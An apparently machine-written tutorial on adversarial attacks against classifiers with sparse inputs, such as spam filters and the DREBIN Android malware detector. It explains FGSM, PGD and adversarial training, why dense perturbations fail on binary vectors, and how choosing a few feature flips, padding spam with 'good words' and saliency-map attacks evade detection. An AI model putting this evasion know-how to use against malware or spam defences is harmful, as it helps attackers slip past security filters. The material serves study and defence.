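# Adversarial attacks and defences for sparse, high-dimensional inputs

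## What are sparse inputs and gradient-based perturbations?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning classifier is a deliberate change to an input that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Most research on such attacks deals with photographs, where changing every pixel imperceptibly is often enough. Spam filters, malware scanners and credit models often work on sparse inputs, which are vectors (ordered lists of numbers) with very many entries, nearly all of them zero. Each non-zero entry records the presence of a particular word, program feature or category.

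Researchers studied adversarial attacks on spam filters before they studied them on deep image classifiers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits two research groups with finding adversarial examples against linear spam filters in 2004. But most later work builds on methods developed on images around 2013 and 2014, which assume inputs that behave like pixels.

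### How words, records and apps become vectors

A one-hot vector represents a word with a 1 at that word's position in the vocabulary and 0s everywhere else. If the vocabulary is cat, chased, dog, slept, the, tree, then "dog" is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and "the" is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The sentence "the dog chased the cat" is then a sequence of five such vectors. A bag of words represents the whole sentence as one vector that counts how often each vocabulary word appears, here (1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 0). It doesn't record word order, so "the cat chased the dog" has the same bag. With a realistic vocabulary of 10,000 words, the bag for this sentence has four non-zero entries and 9,996 zeros.

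*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes both encodings, along with a character-level version of one-hot coding. Neural text models commonly convert the one-hot vectors into embeddings, short dense vectors of real numbers, which an attacker or a trainer can also perturb. Replacing "dog" with "cat" is a token swap, which changes two entries in the one-hot vector, one from 1 to 0 and one from 0 to 1.

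Categorical records also become sparse vectors when each possible value gets its own entry. Suppose an insurance claim has three fields: region (50 possible values), occupation (400) and vehicle model (2,000). Its vector has 2,450 binary entries, exactly three of which are 1, one per field. A vector with two 1s among the occupation entries, or 0.3 in one of them, doesn't represent a valid claim.

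The standard real, full-scale example is DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, gathered apps between August 2010 and October 2012 from the Google Play Store, other app markets, malware forums and similar sources. They labelled an app malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. After removing adware, they had 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones. They extracted eight kinds of strings from each app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares what it needs, and cover hardware, permissions, component names and the system messages the app listens for. The other four come from the disassembled code and include network addresses and calls to sensitive functions.

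The vector has one entry for each distinct string in the collection. An app's entry is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. For example, an app that sends paid text messages has a 1 for telephone hardware and a 1 for the permission to send messages, and may well have a 0 for wifi. A feature flip changes one of these entries from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

The resulting vectors are almost all zeros. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) count 545,333 binary features, of which an app has 48 on average, or about 0.009%. The middle half of the apps have between 23 and 61 features. Malicious apps average 62, and the app with the most has 9,661, under 2% of the total. Two of the eight kinds of feature, network addresses (310,447) and component names (218,951), make up about 97% of all features,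 and Grosse and colleagues note that the addresses are mostly unique to a single app.

Sparsity saves memory because a computer need only store the features an app has. The original detector is a linear model that gives each feature $s$ a weight $w_s$, adds up the weights of the features present, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. Arp and colleagues report that it caught 94% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The apps are old, so these rates don't show how well the detector would work on current phones. Researchers use DREBIN as a common benchmark, and later studies such as *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) train on the same 129,013 apps.

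A model's input vectors make up its feature space, while the apps, documents or claims they represent belong to the problem space. Editing a vector is trivial, but it may be hard to change an app so that it still runs and produces the edited vector.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, defined the attacker's task in a form that later work has kept. Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and $l$ a wrong label. The attacker looks for the smallest change $r$, measured by Euclidean length, such that $f(x + r) = l$ and every pixel of $x + r$ stays between 0 and 1. The changed input $x + r$ is called an adversarial example. More loosely, the term covers any input that is close to a correctly classified original but gets a wrong label.

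An attack is targeted when the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the model should output, and untargeted when any wrong label will do. With only two classes, such as malware and benign, the two are the same. Researchers usually measure an attack by its success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the model misclassify while staying within its budget.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the learned parameters. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers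 make mainly to test a defence against the worst case.

"Close to the original" needs a number. The perturbation budget is the limit on how far the attacker may move an input, and it normally takes the form of a bound on a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a change $v$ with entries $v_1, \dots, v_n$:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

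Setting $p = 1$ gives the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, and $p = 2$ gives the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows without limit the formula approaches the L-infinity norm, the largest single change. The L0 norm falls outside the formula and simply counts the entries that changed. A little arithmetic shows how differently the four treat the same pair of inputs:

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
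|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.01 to each of 10,000 entries | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| One feature flip | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One token swap | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

The first row shows a dense perturbation, which is a small change to most or all entries. It has the same L2 size as a single flip, but its L-infinity size is a hundred times smaller and its L0 size is ten thousand times larger. On binary vectors, L0 and L1 are equal because both count flips, while L-infinity is 1 whether the attacker flips one feature or a thousand.

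### One gradient step

A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. An attacker holds $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to increase the loss, using the input gradient $\nabla_x L$. This vector gives, for each entry of the input, the rate at which the loss rises as that entry increases. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes it in one pass. The gradient has a value for every entry, including those that are zero in $x$. For a DREBIN app, it has 545,333 values, nearly all for features the app lacks.

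Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, so every input entry with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same amount $\varepsilon$. The formula follows from a straight-line approximation, in which a small change $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$, the sum of each entry's change times its gradient. If no entry may move by more than $\varepsilon$ (an L-infinity budget), this sum is largest when each entry moves the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

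Three pixels are enough to see it work. Let the image be $x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.8)$ and let the model compute a score $s = 4x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.8$, which it converts into a probability for class 1 by $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. The score is 0.2 and the probability 0.55, so the model answers "class 1", correctly. With the usual loss $-\ln p$, the input gradient is $-(1-p)$ times the weights, or about (−1.80, 1.35, −0.90), and its signs are (−1, +1, −1). One FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ gives

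$$x' = (0.45,\ 0.25,\ 0.75).$$

The new score is −0.25, the probability of class 1 falls to 0.44, and the predicted class changes. No pixel changed by more than a twentieth of its range. The score fell by 0.45, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights (4 + 3 + 2).

That last product explains why large images are so vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays the same size. With a step of 1/255, the toy image's score would shift by only 0.035 and the model's answer would not change. With 3,000 pixels and the same average weight, the same step would shift the score by 35.

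Goodfellow and colleagues justified tiny budgets by the precision of the sensor. Digital images often store a pixel in 8 bits, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a classifier has no good reason to change its label when every pixel changes by less than that. In their best-known demonstration, they changed how the GoogLeNet network classified a photograph with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after the network's own conversion of pixel values. Their experiments on handwritten digits used a far larger $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, which they justified by noting that the images are essentially ink or no ink and that people still read them easily. The precision argument therefore covers only the smallest budgets. Larger ones have to be justified by what people can see, which, as Carlini and Wagner concede, no norm measures perfectly.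 Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) observed in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that one-hot vectors admit no infinitesimal change, so neither argument has an obvious counterpart for words.

### Many steps, and training against them

FGSM is fast but crude, because a neural network's loss is not a straight line and the best direction can change along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and checks the budget after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. With $x^t$ for the input after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted changes, it reads

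$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves a point outside the budget to the nearest permitted point. Under an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each coordinate to its permitted range. In the toy image, three steps of 0.02 would lower the first pixel from 0.5 to 0.44, and projection moves it back to 0.45. PGD ends at the same point as FGSM in this example because a linear score has the same gradient signs everywhere. On a real network, PGD usually finds a stronger attack than FGSM does.

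PGD can get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that attacks relying on gradients alone would not generally do much better than PGD. The evidence is good for the cases they tested, which were two image datasets (handwritten digits and small colour photographs) under an L-infinity budget.

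Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the lesson. At each step the trainer perturbs the current examples to raise the model's loss, keeps their correct labels, and updates the model on the perturbed versions. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation over a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

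The attacker's problem, shown in brackets, is to find the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The trainer then looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. FGSM and PGD both solve the inner problem approximately, FGSM in one step and PGD in many.

Adversarial training made image classifiers much more robust, but not completely. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses, and its error on FGSM examples dropped from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers against PGD, and under their strongest attacks these kept more than 89% accuracy on digits but only 46% on colour photographs. NIST still counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, though it requires extra computation and usually reduces accuracy on clean data.

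If the worst-case loss is small, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model on those examples. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and whoever sets up the training has to choose $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues chose a small L-infinity ball because it roughly captures which images look alike. For an Android app, $\mathcal{S}$ would be a set of permitted feature flips, and the inner maximisation would become a discrete search over combinations of these flips.

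## Why do small changes to many entries fail on sparse inputs?

Standard adversarial training makes small changes to many entries of an input, which Miyato and colleagues called "inappropriate for sparse high-dimensional inputs such as one-hot word representations". They perturbed embeddings instead, because one-hot vectors don't allow infinitesimal changes. Other reasons are easiest to see in a linear model.

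If the model computes the score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, an FGSM step shifts it by $\varepsilon m n$, as in the toy image, where $m$ is the mean size of a weight and $n$ is the number of entries. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for logistic regression, no other change within the same L-infinity budget does more damage. The shift is a sum of tiny terms, one per entry, and the attack needs nearly all of them. It also requires that every entry be free to move by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction helps, and that the model be able to receive the result as an input. Pixels nearly meet both conditions.

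Suppose a spam filter has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and weights of mean size 0.01, and a high score means "legitimate". A spammer's message contains 100 different words. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a shift of 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10, which is ten times the most that 100 words of average weight can contribute to the score. The spammer can achieve almost none of this shift.

### What goes wrong with a binary vector

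Any two different binary vectors are 1 apart in L-infinity distance, so no L-infinity budget sets a useful limit on changes. A budget below 1 allows no valid input except the original, while a budget of 1 allows all $2^{10{,}000}$ of them, including the empty message and the message that uses the entire vocabulary.

Small changes fail when an entry's possible values are far apart, which isn't true of all discrete inputs. An 8-bit pixel is discrete, but a budget of 8/255 still leaves a mid-grey pixel 17 values to choose from, while a binary feature has only two values, at opposite ends of its range. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) notes more generally that small perturbations in discrete domains can produce feature vectors that cannot occur in practice, so the usual measures of robustness don't transfer easily.

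Embeddings bring words closer together but leave gaps between them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures how far each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a small language model, lies from its nearest neighbour. The closest pair is 0.030 apart in L-infinity distance, and the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper's perturbation budget of 0.001 is a thirtieth of the smallest distance, so it can't turn one token's embedding into another's. The paper states that it targets continuous perturbations, not word substitutions.

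Work on categorical data usually counts how many features change rather than measuring the size of each change. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) limits the number of changed features, which is the L0 distance. It gives genetics as an example where this limit is natural, because only a few nucleotides mutate. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) likewise lets the attacker change $k$ features, each to any permitted value.

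**Many entries cannot move in the helpful direction.** An absent word's entry is 0 and can only rise, and a present word's entry is 1 and can only fall. FGSM would push an absent word with a negative weight below 0 and a present word with a positive weight above 1, but clipping to the range from 0 to 1 cancels both moves. If we assume that the signs of the weights let half the entries move helpfully, and that those weights are of average size, the spammer's shift drops from 10 to 5. If nearly every absent word counted as evidence of spam, far fewer entries could move helpfully.

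**The result is no longer sparse.** With an even split, 4,950 of the 9,900 absent words rise from 0 to 0.1. The 100 present words stay non-zero, at either 1 or 0.9, so the vector now has about 5,050 non-zero entries. The sum of all entries rises from 100 to 590. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 7.1, which is about 71% of the message's length of 10. In an image of 10,000 mid-grey pixels, a full FGSM step with the same $\varepsilon$ has a length of 10, which is 20% of the image's length of 50. The filter was not trained on messages containing a tenth of each of 4,950 words, so its score for one is poor evidence of how it classifies real messages.

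**Rounding removes the whole change.** The simplest way to get back to a valid vector is to round entries above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. The absent words at 0.1 return to 0 and the present words at 0.9 return to 1, so the spammer is left with the original message. This happens for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.5, even with extra PGD steps, because the budget caps the total movement of each entry. If $\varepsilon$ is above 0.5, all 5,000 helpful entries flip together, because FGSM moves each of them by the same amount.

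The same is true of one-hot words if rounding picks the largest entry. The original word's entry is still at least $1 - \varepsilon$ and every other entry is at most $\varepsilon$, so the word can change only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, $\varepsilon$ was 0.25, so rounding each pixel to ink or no ink would undo the attack on every pixel that started fully black or white. The attack worked because grey pixels are also valid. Photographs show a mild form of this problem. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) examines 35 attack methods and finds that almost all of them produce real-valued images, some of which stop fooling the classifier once the pixels are rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 255. But this rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/510 of its range, compared with up to half the range for a binary feature.

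The spammer's options look like this:

| Change to the message | Entries changed | Shift in score | Valid binary vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with no limits on entries | 10,000 | 10 | No |
| FGSM with entries kept between 0 and 1 | about 5,000 | 5 | No |
| The same, rounded at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Yes, the original |
| Ten helpful flips of weight 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |

Ten flips shift the score as much as the clipped FGSM step because each flip moves its entry ten times as far and these ten weights are fifty times the average. Those ten weights add up to only 5 of the model's total weight of 100, so the mean can still be 0.01. If every weight were 0.01, ten flips would shift the score by only 0.1, and the spammer would need 500 flips to shift it by 5. The number of flips needed therefore depends on the largest weights rather than on the average weight, which determines the effect of the dense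 attack.

### Word counts and TF-IDF weights

Many text classifiers don't use binary entries, but small changes can still be impossible. Word counts, for example, are whole numbers, so an absent word's count can't rise by less than 1, and any two different vectors are at least 1 apart.

TF-IDF weights look more like pixel values because they are fractions. A word's weight is its share of the document's words multiplied by the logarithm of its rarity, which is the number of documents in a collection divided by the number that contain the word. In a document of 200 words, a single occurrence of a word found in one document in 100 has a weight of about 0.023, and a single occurrence of a word found in one in 10,000 has a weight of about 0.046. Each weight is close to the smallest non-zero value that word can have in a document of that length. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03, an attacker could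 insert the first word but not the second, a distinction that has little to do with what a reader would notice.

An attacker can slightly lower many weights at once. Adding ten neutral words to the document lowers the weight of every word already in it by about 5%, since each now makes up a smaller share. But an attacker can't slightly raise the weights of thousands of absent words, because each would have to appear at least once and a short document doesn't have room for them.

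### The worst case under a few flips

For a linear model with binary inputs, the strongest attack with at most $k$ flips is easy to find exactly. Flipping an absent feature adds its weight to the score, and flipping a present feature subtracts its weight. The gain from flipping feature $i$ is therefore

$$g_i = (1 - 2x_i)\,w_i.$$

The gains simply add up, because in a linear model the effect of one flip doesn't depend on the others. Write the gains in descending order as $g_{(1)} \ge g_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge g_{(n)}$. The largest possible rise in the score is then

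$$\max_{\text{at most } k \text{ flips}} \Delta s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \max(g_{(j)}, 0).$$

Any set of $k$ flips other than the top $k$ by gain leaves out a flip with a gain at least as large as one it includes. Swapping the two can't lower the total, and repeating the swap leads to the top $k$, so no other set has a larger total. We take the maximum with zero because an attacker can stop early when no helpful flips remain.

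Suppose five features have weights (−0.9, 0.7, −0.4, 0.2, 0.3), the first and fourth are present, and $b$ is −0.5. The score is −0.9 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −1.2. The gains from flipping each feature are (0.9, 0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.3). Removing the first feature raises the score to −0.3, and then adding the second raises it to 0.4, so the fewest flips that change the sign is two.

Categorical records need a small adjustment because changing a field lowers one entry and raises another. The gain from replacing value $a$ with value $c$ is $w_c - w_a$. The attacker finds the best replacement within each field and then takes the $k$ fields with the largest gains. Before sorting, the attacker leaves out any changes that are impossible in practice. Rules that link features are harder to handle because the attacker can no longer choose each flip independently.

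In this linear case, the gradient of the score is the weight vector, so the gradient is all we need to find the worst flips. On sparse inputs, the uniform small step fails, but the gradient still ranks the features. The worst flips are harder to find in a neural network because one flip can change the effect of another, and there are about $2.7 \times 10^{33}$ ways to choose ten features from 10,000, far too many to try.

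### Sparse classifiers are still easy to fool

Classifiers with sparse inputs are still vulnerable. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, attacked several text classifiers by replacing words with near-synonyms, changing about 10% of the words on average. One target was naive Bayes, a linear classifier, which used binary bags of words. Its accuracy fell from 88.01% to 44.50% on Yelp reviews, and from 97.1% to 15.1% on a public collection of spam and ordinary email. With random changes, its accuracy was 86.8% and 97.7% respectively, so the large drops came from choosing the words well.

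People could still classify most of the altered texts. On samples of 100, human judges correctly classified 93% of the original reviews and 87% of the altered ones, and they did slightly better on altered emails than on the originals. Some substitutions changed the meaning, though. One published example turns a complaint about the "second worst" Thai food into the "second largest", which removes real evidence that the review is negative. When judges compared 500 original and altered reviews side by side, they rated 286 pairs 4 or 5 out of 5 for similarity and 93 pairs 1 or 2. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from changes in meaning.

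Kuleshov and colleagues trace these weaknesses to chance patterns in the training data. With a large vocabulary and limited text, some words will appear more often in one class by luck. For example, if "definitely" happens to occur more often in positive reviews and "certainly" doesn't, the classifier learns a positive weight for "definitely". An attacker can then replace "certainly" with "definitely" to push a review towards "positive" without changing its meaning.

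Their analysis starts from words that are equally likely in both classes. A word is spurious if the logarithm of its observed frequency in one class over its observed frequency in the other exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. For naive Bayes, this log-ratio is the weight that the model gives the word. If there are $V$ uninformative words, each with probability at most $p$ of filling any given place in a text, the expected number of spurious ones is at least

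$$V\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma(p)}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2(p) = \frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. $D$ is the size of the training data, measured in words in the proof but in documents in the set-up. Rarer words have a larger $\sigma$, so more of them cross the threshold by chance.

The bound in this formula depends heavily on how rare the words are. Suppose there are 10 million words of training text, 50,000 uninformative vocabulary words and a threshold of 0.5, which means that a word looks about 1.65 times as frequent in one class. If each word has a probability of one in 100,000, it appears about 100 times and the bound is far below one spurious word. At one in a million, it appears about ten times and the bound rises to roughly 2,850. The normal approximation is rough for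 words that rare, so the second number only indicates scale.

The same analysis limits how many words an attacker needs to add. Let a text have $L$ words, of which at most a fraction $r$ are informative, and let each informative word contribute at most $\eta$ to the correct class. With probability at least $1 - \rho$, the number of insertions needed is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{rL\eta}{\sigma(p)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\rho^{1/V}\right)} \right\rceil.$$

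The numerator is the total strength of the informative words in the text, and the denominator is a lower bound on the strength of the best spurious word. For a 200-word text with 20 informative words of strength 1, the million-to-one vocabulary above and $\rho = 0.05$, the limit is 17 insertions. The proof somewhat overestimates the attack because it assumes that the best 17 words all reach a strength guaranteed only for the single best one. Repeating the best word would remove the need for this assumption in a model that counts occurrences, but not in a binary bag of words, where the second copy has no effect.

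In naive Bayes, a word that appears more often in one class by chance automatically raises that class's score, but for neural networks, Kuleshov and colleagues have to assume that adding a spurious word raises the wrong class's score by at least $\gamma$. Their transfer test suggests that chance correlations both models learn from the training data are only part of why the attacks work. Yelp reviews altered to fool naive Bayes lowered the accuracy of an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, from 94.70% to 80.76%, while reviews altered to fool the LSTM itself lowered it to 33.19%.

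Kuleshov and colleagues' experiment on genes also fits the theory poorly. They trained naive Bayes on 100,000 DNA sequences to tell mouse genes from scrambled copies, using counts of the 256 possible four-letter strings. Changing about 5% of the letters, in ways that left the encoded protein the same, cut accuracy from 88.5% to 8.7%. With so few features and so much data, large weights are very unlikely to have arisen by chance. The attack probably exploited real statistical differences between genes and scrambled copies that don't affect the protein. Kuleshov and colleagues say the same may happen in text, where a word like "awfully" appears in both praise and complaints but may be more common in one.

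### Is linearity really the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues extended the $\varepsilon m n$ argument from linear models to deep networks. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because their designers make them behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested nearly the opposite, that highly non-linear networks misclassify inputs in small, scattered regions too rare to show up in a test set. The main evidence for the linear view was the success of FGSM, which uses a single straight-line step.

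In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin objected that the change in the score grows with $n$ but so does the score itself, so their ratio stays the same. They tested this by enlarging images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, over fifty times as many. To fool a linear classifier on 99% of the digits, they needed a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so adding pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

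The objection holds only if the weights and input values keep the same distribution as $n$ grows, and sparse data don't meet this condition. If the spam filter's vocabulary grows from 10,000 to 100,000 words with the same mean weight, the unrestricted FGSM shift grows tenfold, but the message still contains 100 words and its own contribution to the score stays about the same. In theory, dense perturbations therefore get stronger relative to that contribution as the vocabulary grows, but they remain useless because no message corresponds to them.

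Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples, by building a linear problem that has none. Every image was random noise on the left half and either solid black or solid white on the right. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise, and pushing an image towards the boundary turned its right half grey, which people would also find ambiguous.

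One explanation is that a class boundary can lie very close to the data if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Such a tilt barely reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Rare words correspond to such directions. A word that appears in one message in 10,000 has almost no variance, so a spam filter can give it a large, mistaken weight with little effect on its test score. A spammer can then insert the word whenever it helps a message get past the filter.

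Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation on trained image classifiers. Many networks are piecewise linear: they follow one linear formula in each small region of the input space and switch formulas at the borders. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every switch on the straight line between an image and its FGSM version. If the linear explanation were strictly true, there would be no switches. They found many, and in one set of normally trained networks the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many switches as a random direction.

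Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that a network could switch formulas often and still keep roughly the same slope, so they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way. The mean error was above 250%. A few extreme images can inflate a mean of relative errors, but the result is hard to reconcile with a nearly constant gradient. They also found that adversarially trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces. If excessive linearity caused the weakness, one would expect the more robust networks to be less linear.

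*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) gives the strongest theoretical support for the linear view. It shows that for two-layer networks with random weights and inputs of dimension $d$ and length $\sqrt{d}$, with high probability the output's size and the gradient's length are both about 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$. A single gradient step of roughly constant length therefore flips the sign of the output, and that length is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's, or around 1% when $d$ is 10,000. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for random networks with more layers.

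These proofs apply to untrained networks, so they don't contradict Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements on trained ones. They also assume inputs with a much greater Euclidean length than typical sparse vectors have. For 10,000 entries the assumed length is 100, but a message with 100 ones and zeros elsewhere has length 10.

Other evidence on trained image classifiers is mixed. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) defends local linearity with plots in which the class boundaries near randomly chosen photographs look almost straight, but each plot shows only a two-dimensional slice. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) finds that linearity alone may not explain the loss of accuracy, and that it has a stronger effect when combined with the requirement that a classifier's output probabilities add up to one. *Adversarial Machine Learning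 in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, notes that successful attacks and defences have relied on the linear hypothesis despite the criticism. Their success isn't strong evidence for the hypothesis, because an attack only needs the gradient to point in a helpful direction.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still calls the cause an open problem. It describes a third explanation, that classifiers rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that small perturbations can alter. The main evidence is that a model trained only on adversarial examples, with the wrong labels the attacks produced, still does well on ordinary test images. These patterns look more like the statistics behind the gene result than like Kuleshov and colleagues' spurious words, which predict nothing outside the training data.

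Dimension may also affect attacks differently in text than in images. In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) note that higher dimension tends to make image classifiers easier to attack. They found that attacks on text classifiers worked well only when the target's embeddings had the same number of dimensions as those of the model they had made the attack for. This result concerns the length of the embeddings and doesn't show what happens as a vocabulary grows.

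The problems with small dense steps on binary vectors come from which inputs are valid, so they remain however this dispute ends. The top-$k$ formula, however, does depend on linearity, so it is only approximate for a neural network. Sotoudeh and Thakur found large gradient errors in image classifiers even for small steps, and a flip moves an entry much further, across its whole range. An attacker who ranks flips by their gradients therefore has to check the best candidates by running the model on them.

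## How can a gradient choose a few whole features to change?

Spammers were padding their messages with words typical of legitimate email years before anyone attacked a deep network, which is a rough version of the top-$k$ rule for linear models. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well this padding works. They trained two filters, one naive Bayes and one logistic regression, on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters are linear models with a weight for each of nearly 290,000 features, and they block a message if its score exceeds a threshold.

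A spammer who knows nothing about the filter has to guess which words help. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam did better. With the best source of text for each filter, 112 such words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and 149 got half of it past logistic regression. A spammer who could also send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for logistic regression, although finding them took more than 60,000 test messages.

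Logistic regression let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it because it gave some words large weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, on a scale where a total of −1 lets half of the blocked spam through. As in the toy spam filter, the largest weights determine how few changes an attacker needs.

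Retraining the filters on padded messages restored the share of spam they blocked to about its level before the attack. But the experiment tested the retrained filters on the same word lists, so it doesn't show how well they would block spam padded with new ones. Lowd and Meek say the outcome depends on whether the filter or the spammer adapts faster.

The only purpose of the 60,000 test messages was to find which words had the most helpful weights. An attacker who can read the weights can rank the words without sending any test messages.

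### From weights to derivatives

A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature. The nearest substitute is the derivative of the loss with respect to the feature's entry, which depends on the rest of the input. Putting it in place of the weight turns the exact gain from a flip into an estimate:

$$g_i \approx (1 - 2x_i)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative and moves every entry. The attacks in this section rank the entries by the size of their derivatives, then move one or two of them all the way.

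Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced an influential early version for images. They work with the network's outputs rather than its loss. Let $F_j(x)$ be the output for class $j$, and let $t$ be the class the attacker wants. They compute the derivative of every output with respect to every input entry, and give each entry a saliency score:

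$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The score is 0 if raising the entry would lower the output for the target class or raise the combined output for the other classes. The attacker changes the entry with the highest score, recomputes all the derivatives, and repeats until the network predicts $t$ or the number of changed entries reaches a limit. That limit is an L0 budget, so a chosen pixel can take any value in its range.

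In practice, very few pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues choose pixels in pairs. In their example, raising one pixel changes the target output at a rate of 5 and the other outputs at a rate of 0.1, while the rates for another pixel are −0.5 and −6. Each pixel alone fails one condition and scores 0. Adding their rates gives 4.5 and −5.9, which meet both conditions and give a score of about 26.6.

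An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 306,936 pairs, which a computer can search quickly, but the DREBIN features have about 149 billion. Searching the pairs is unnecessary when the outputs are probabilities. Probabilities add up to 1, so when the target's probability rises, the combined probability of the others falls at the same rate. The two conditions are therefore equivalent, the score is the square of the target's derivative, and the best pair is the two entries with the largest derivatives. The rates in the example don't add up to zero, so they must describe raw outputs rather than probabilities.

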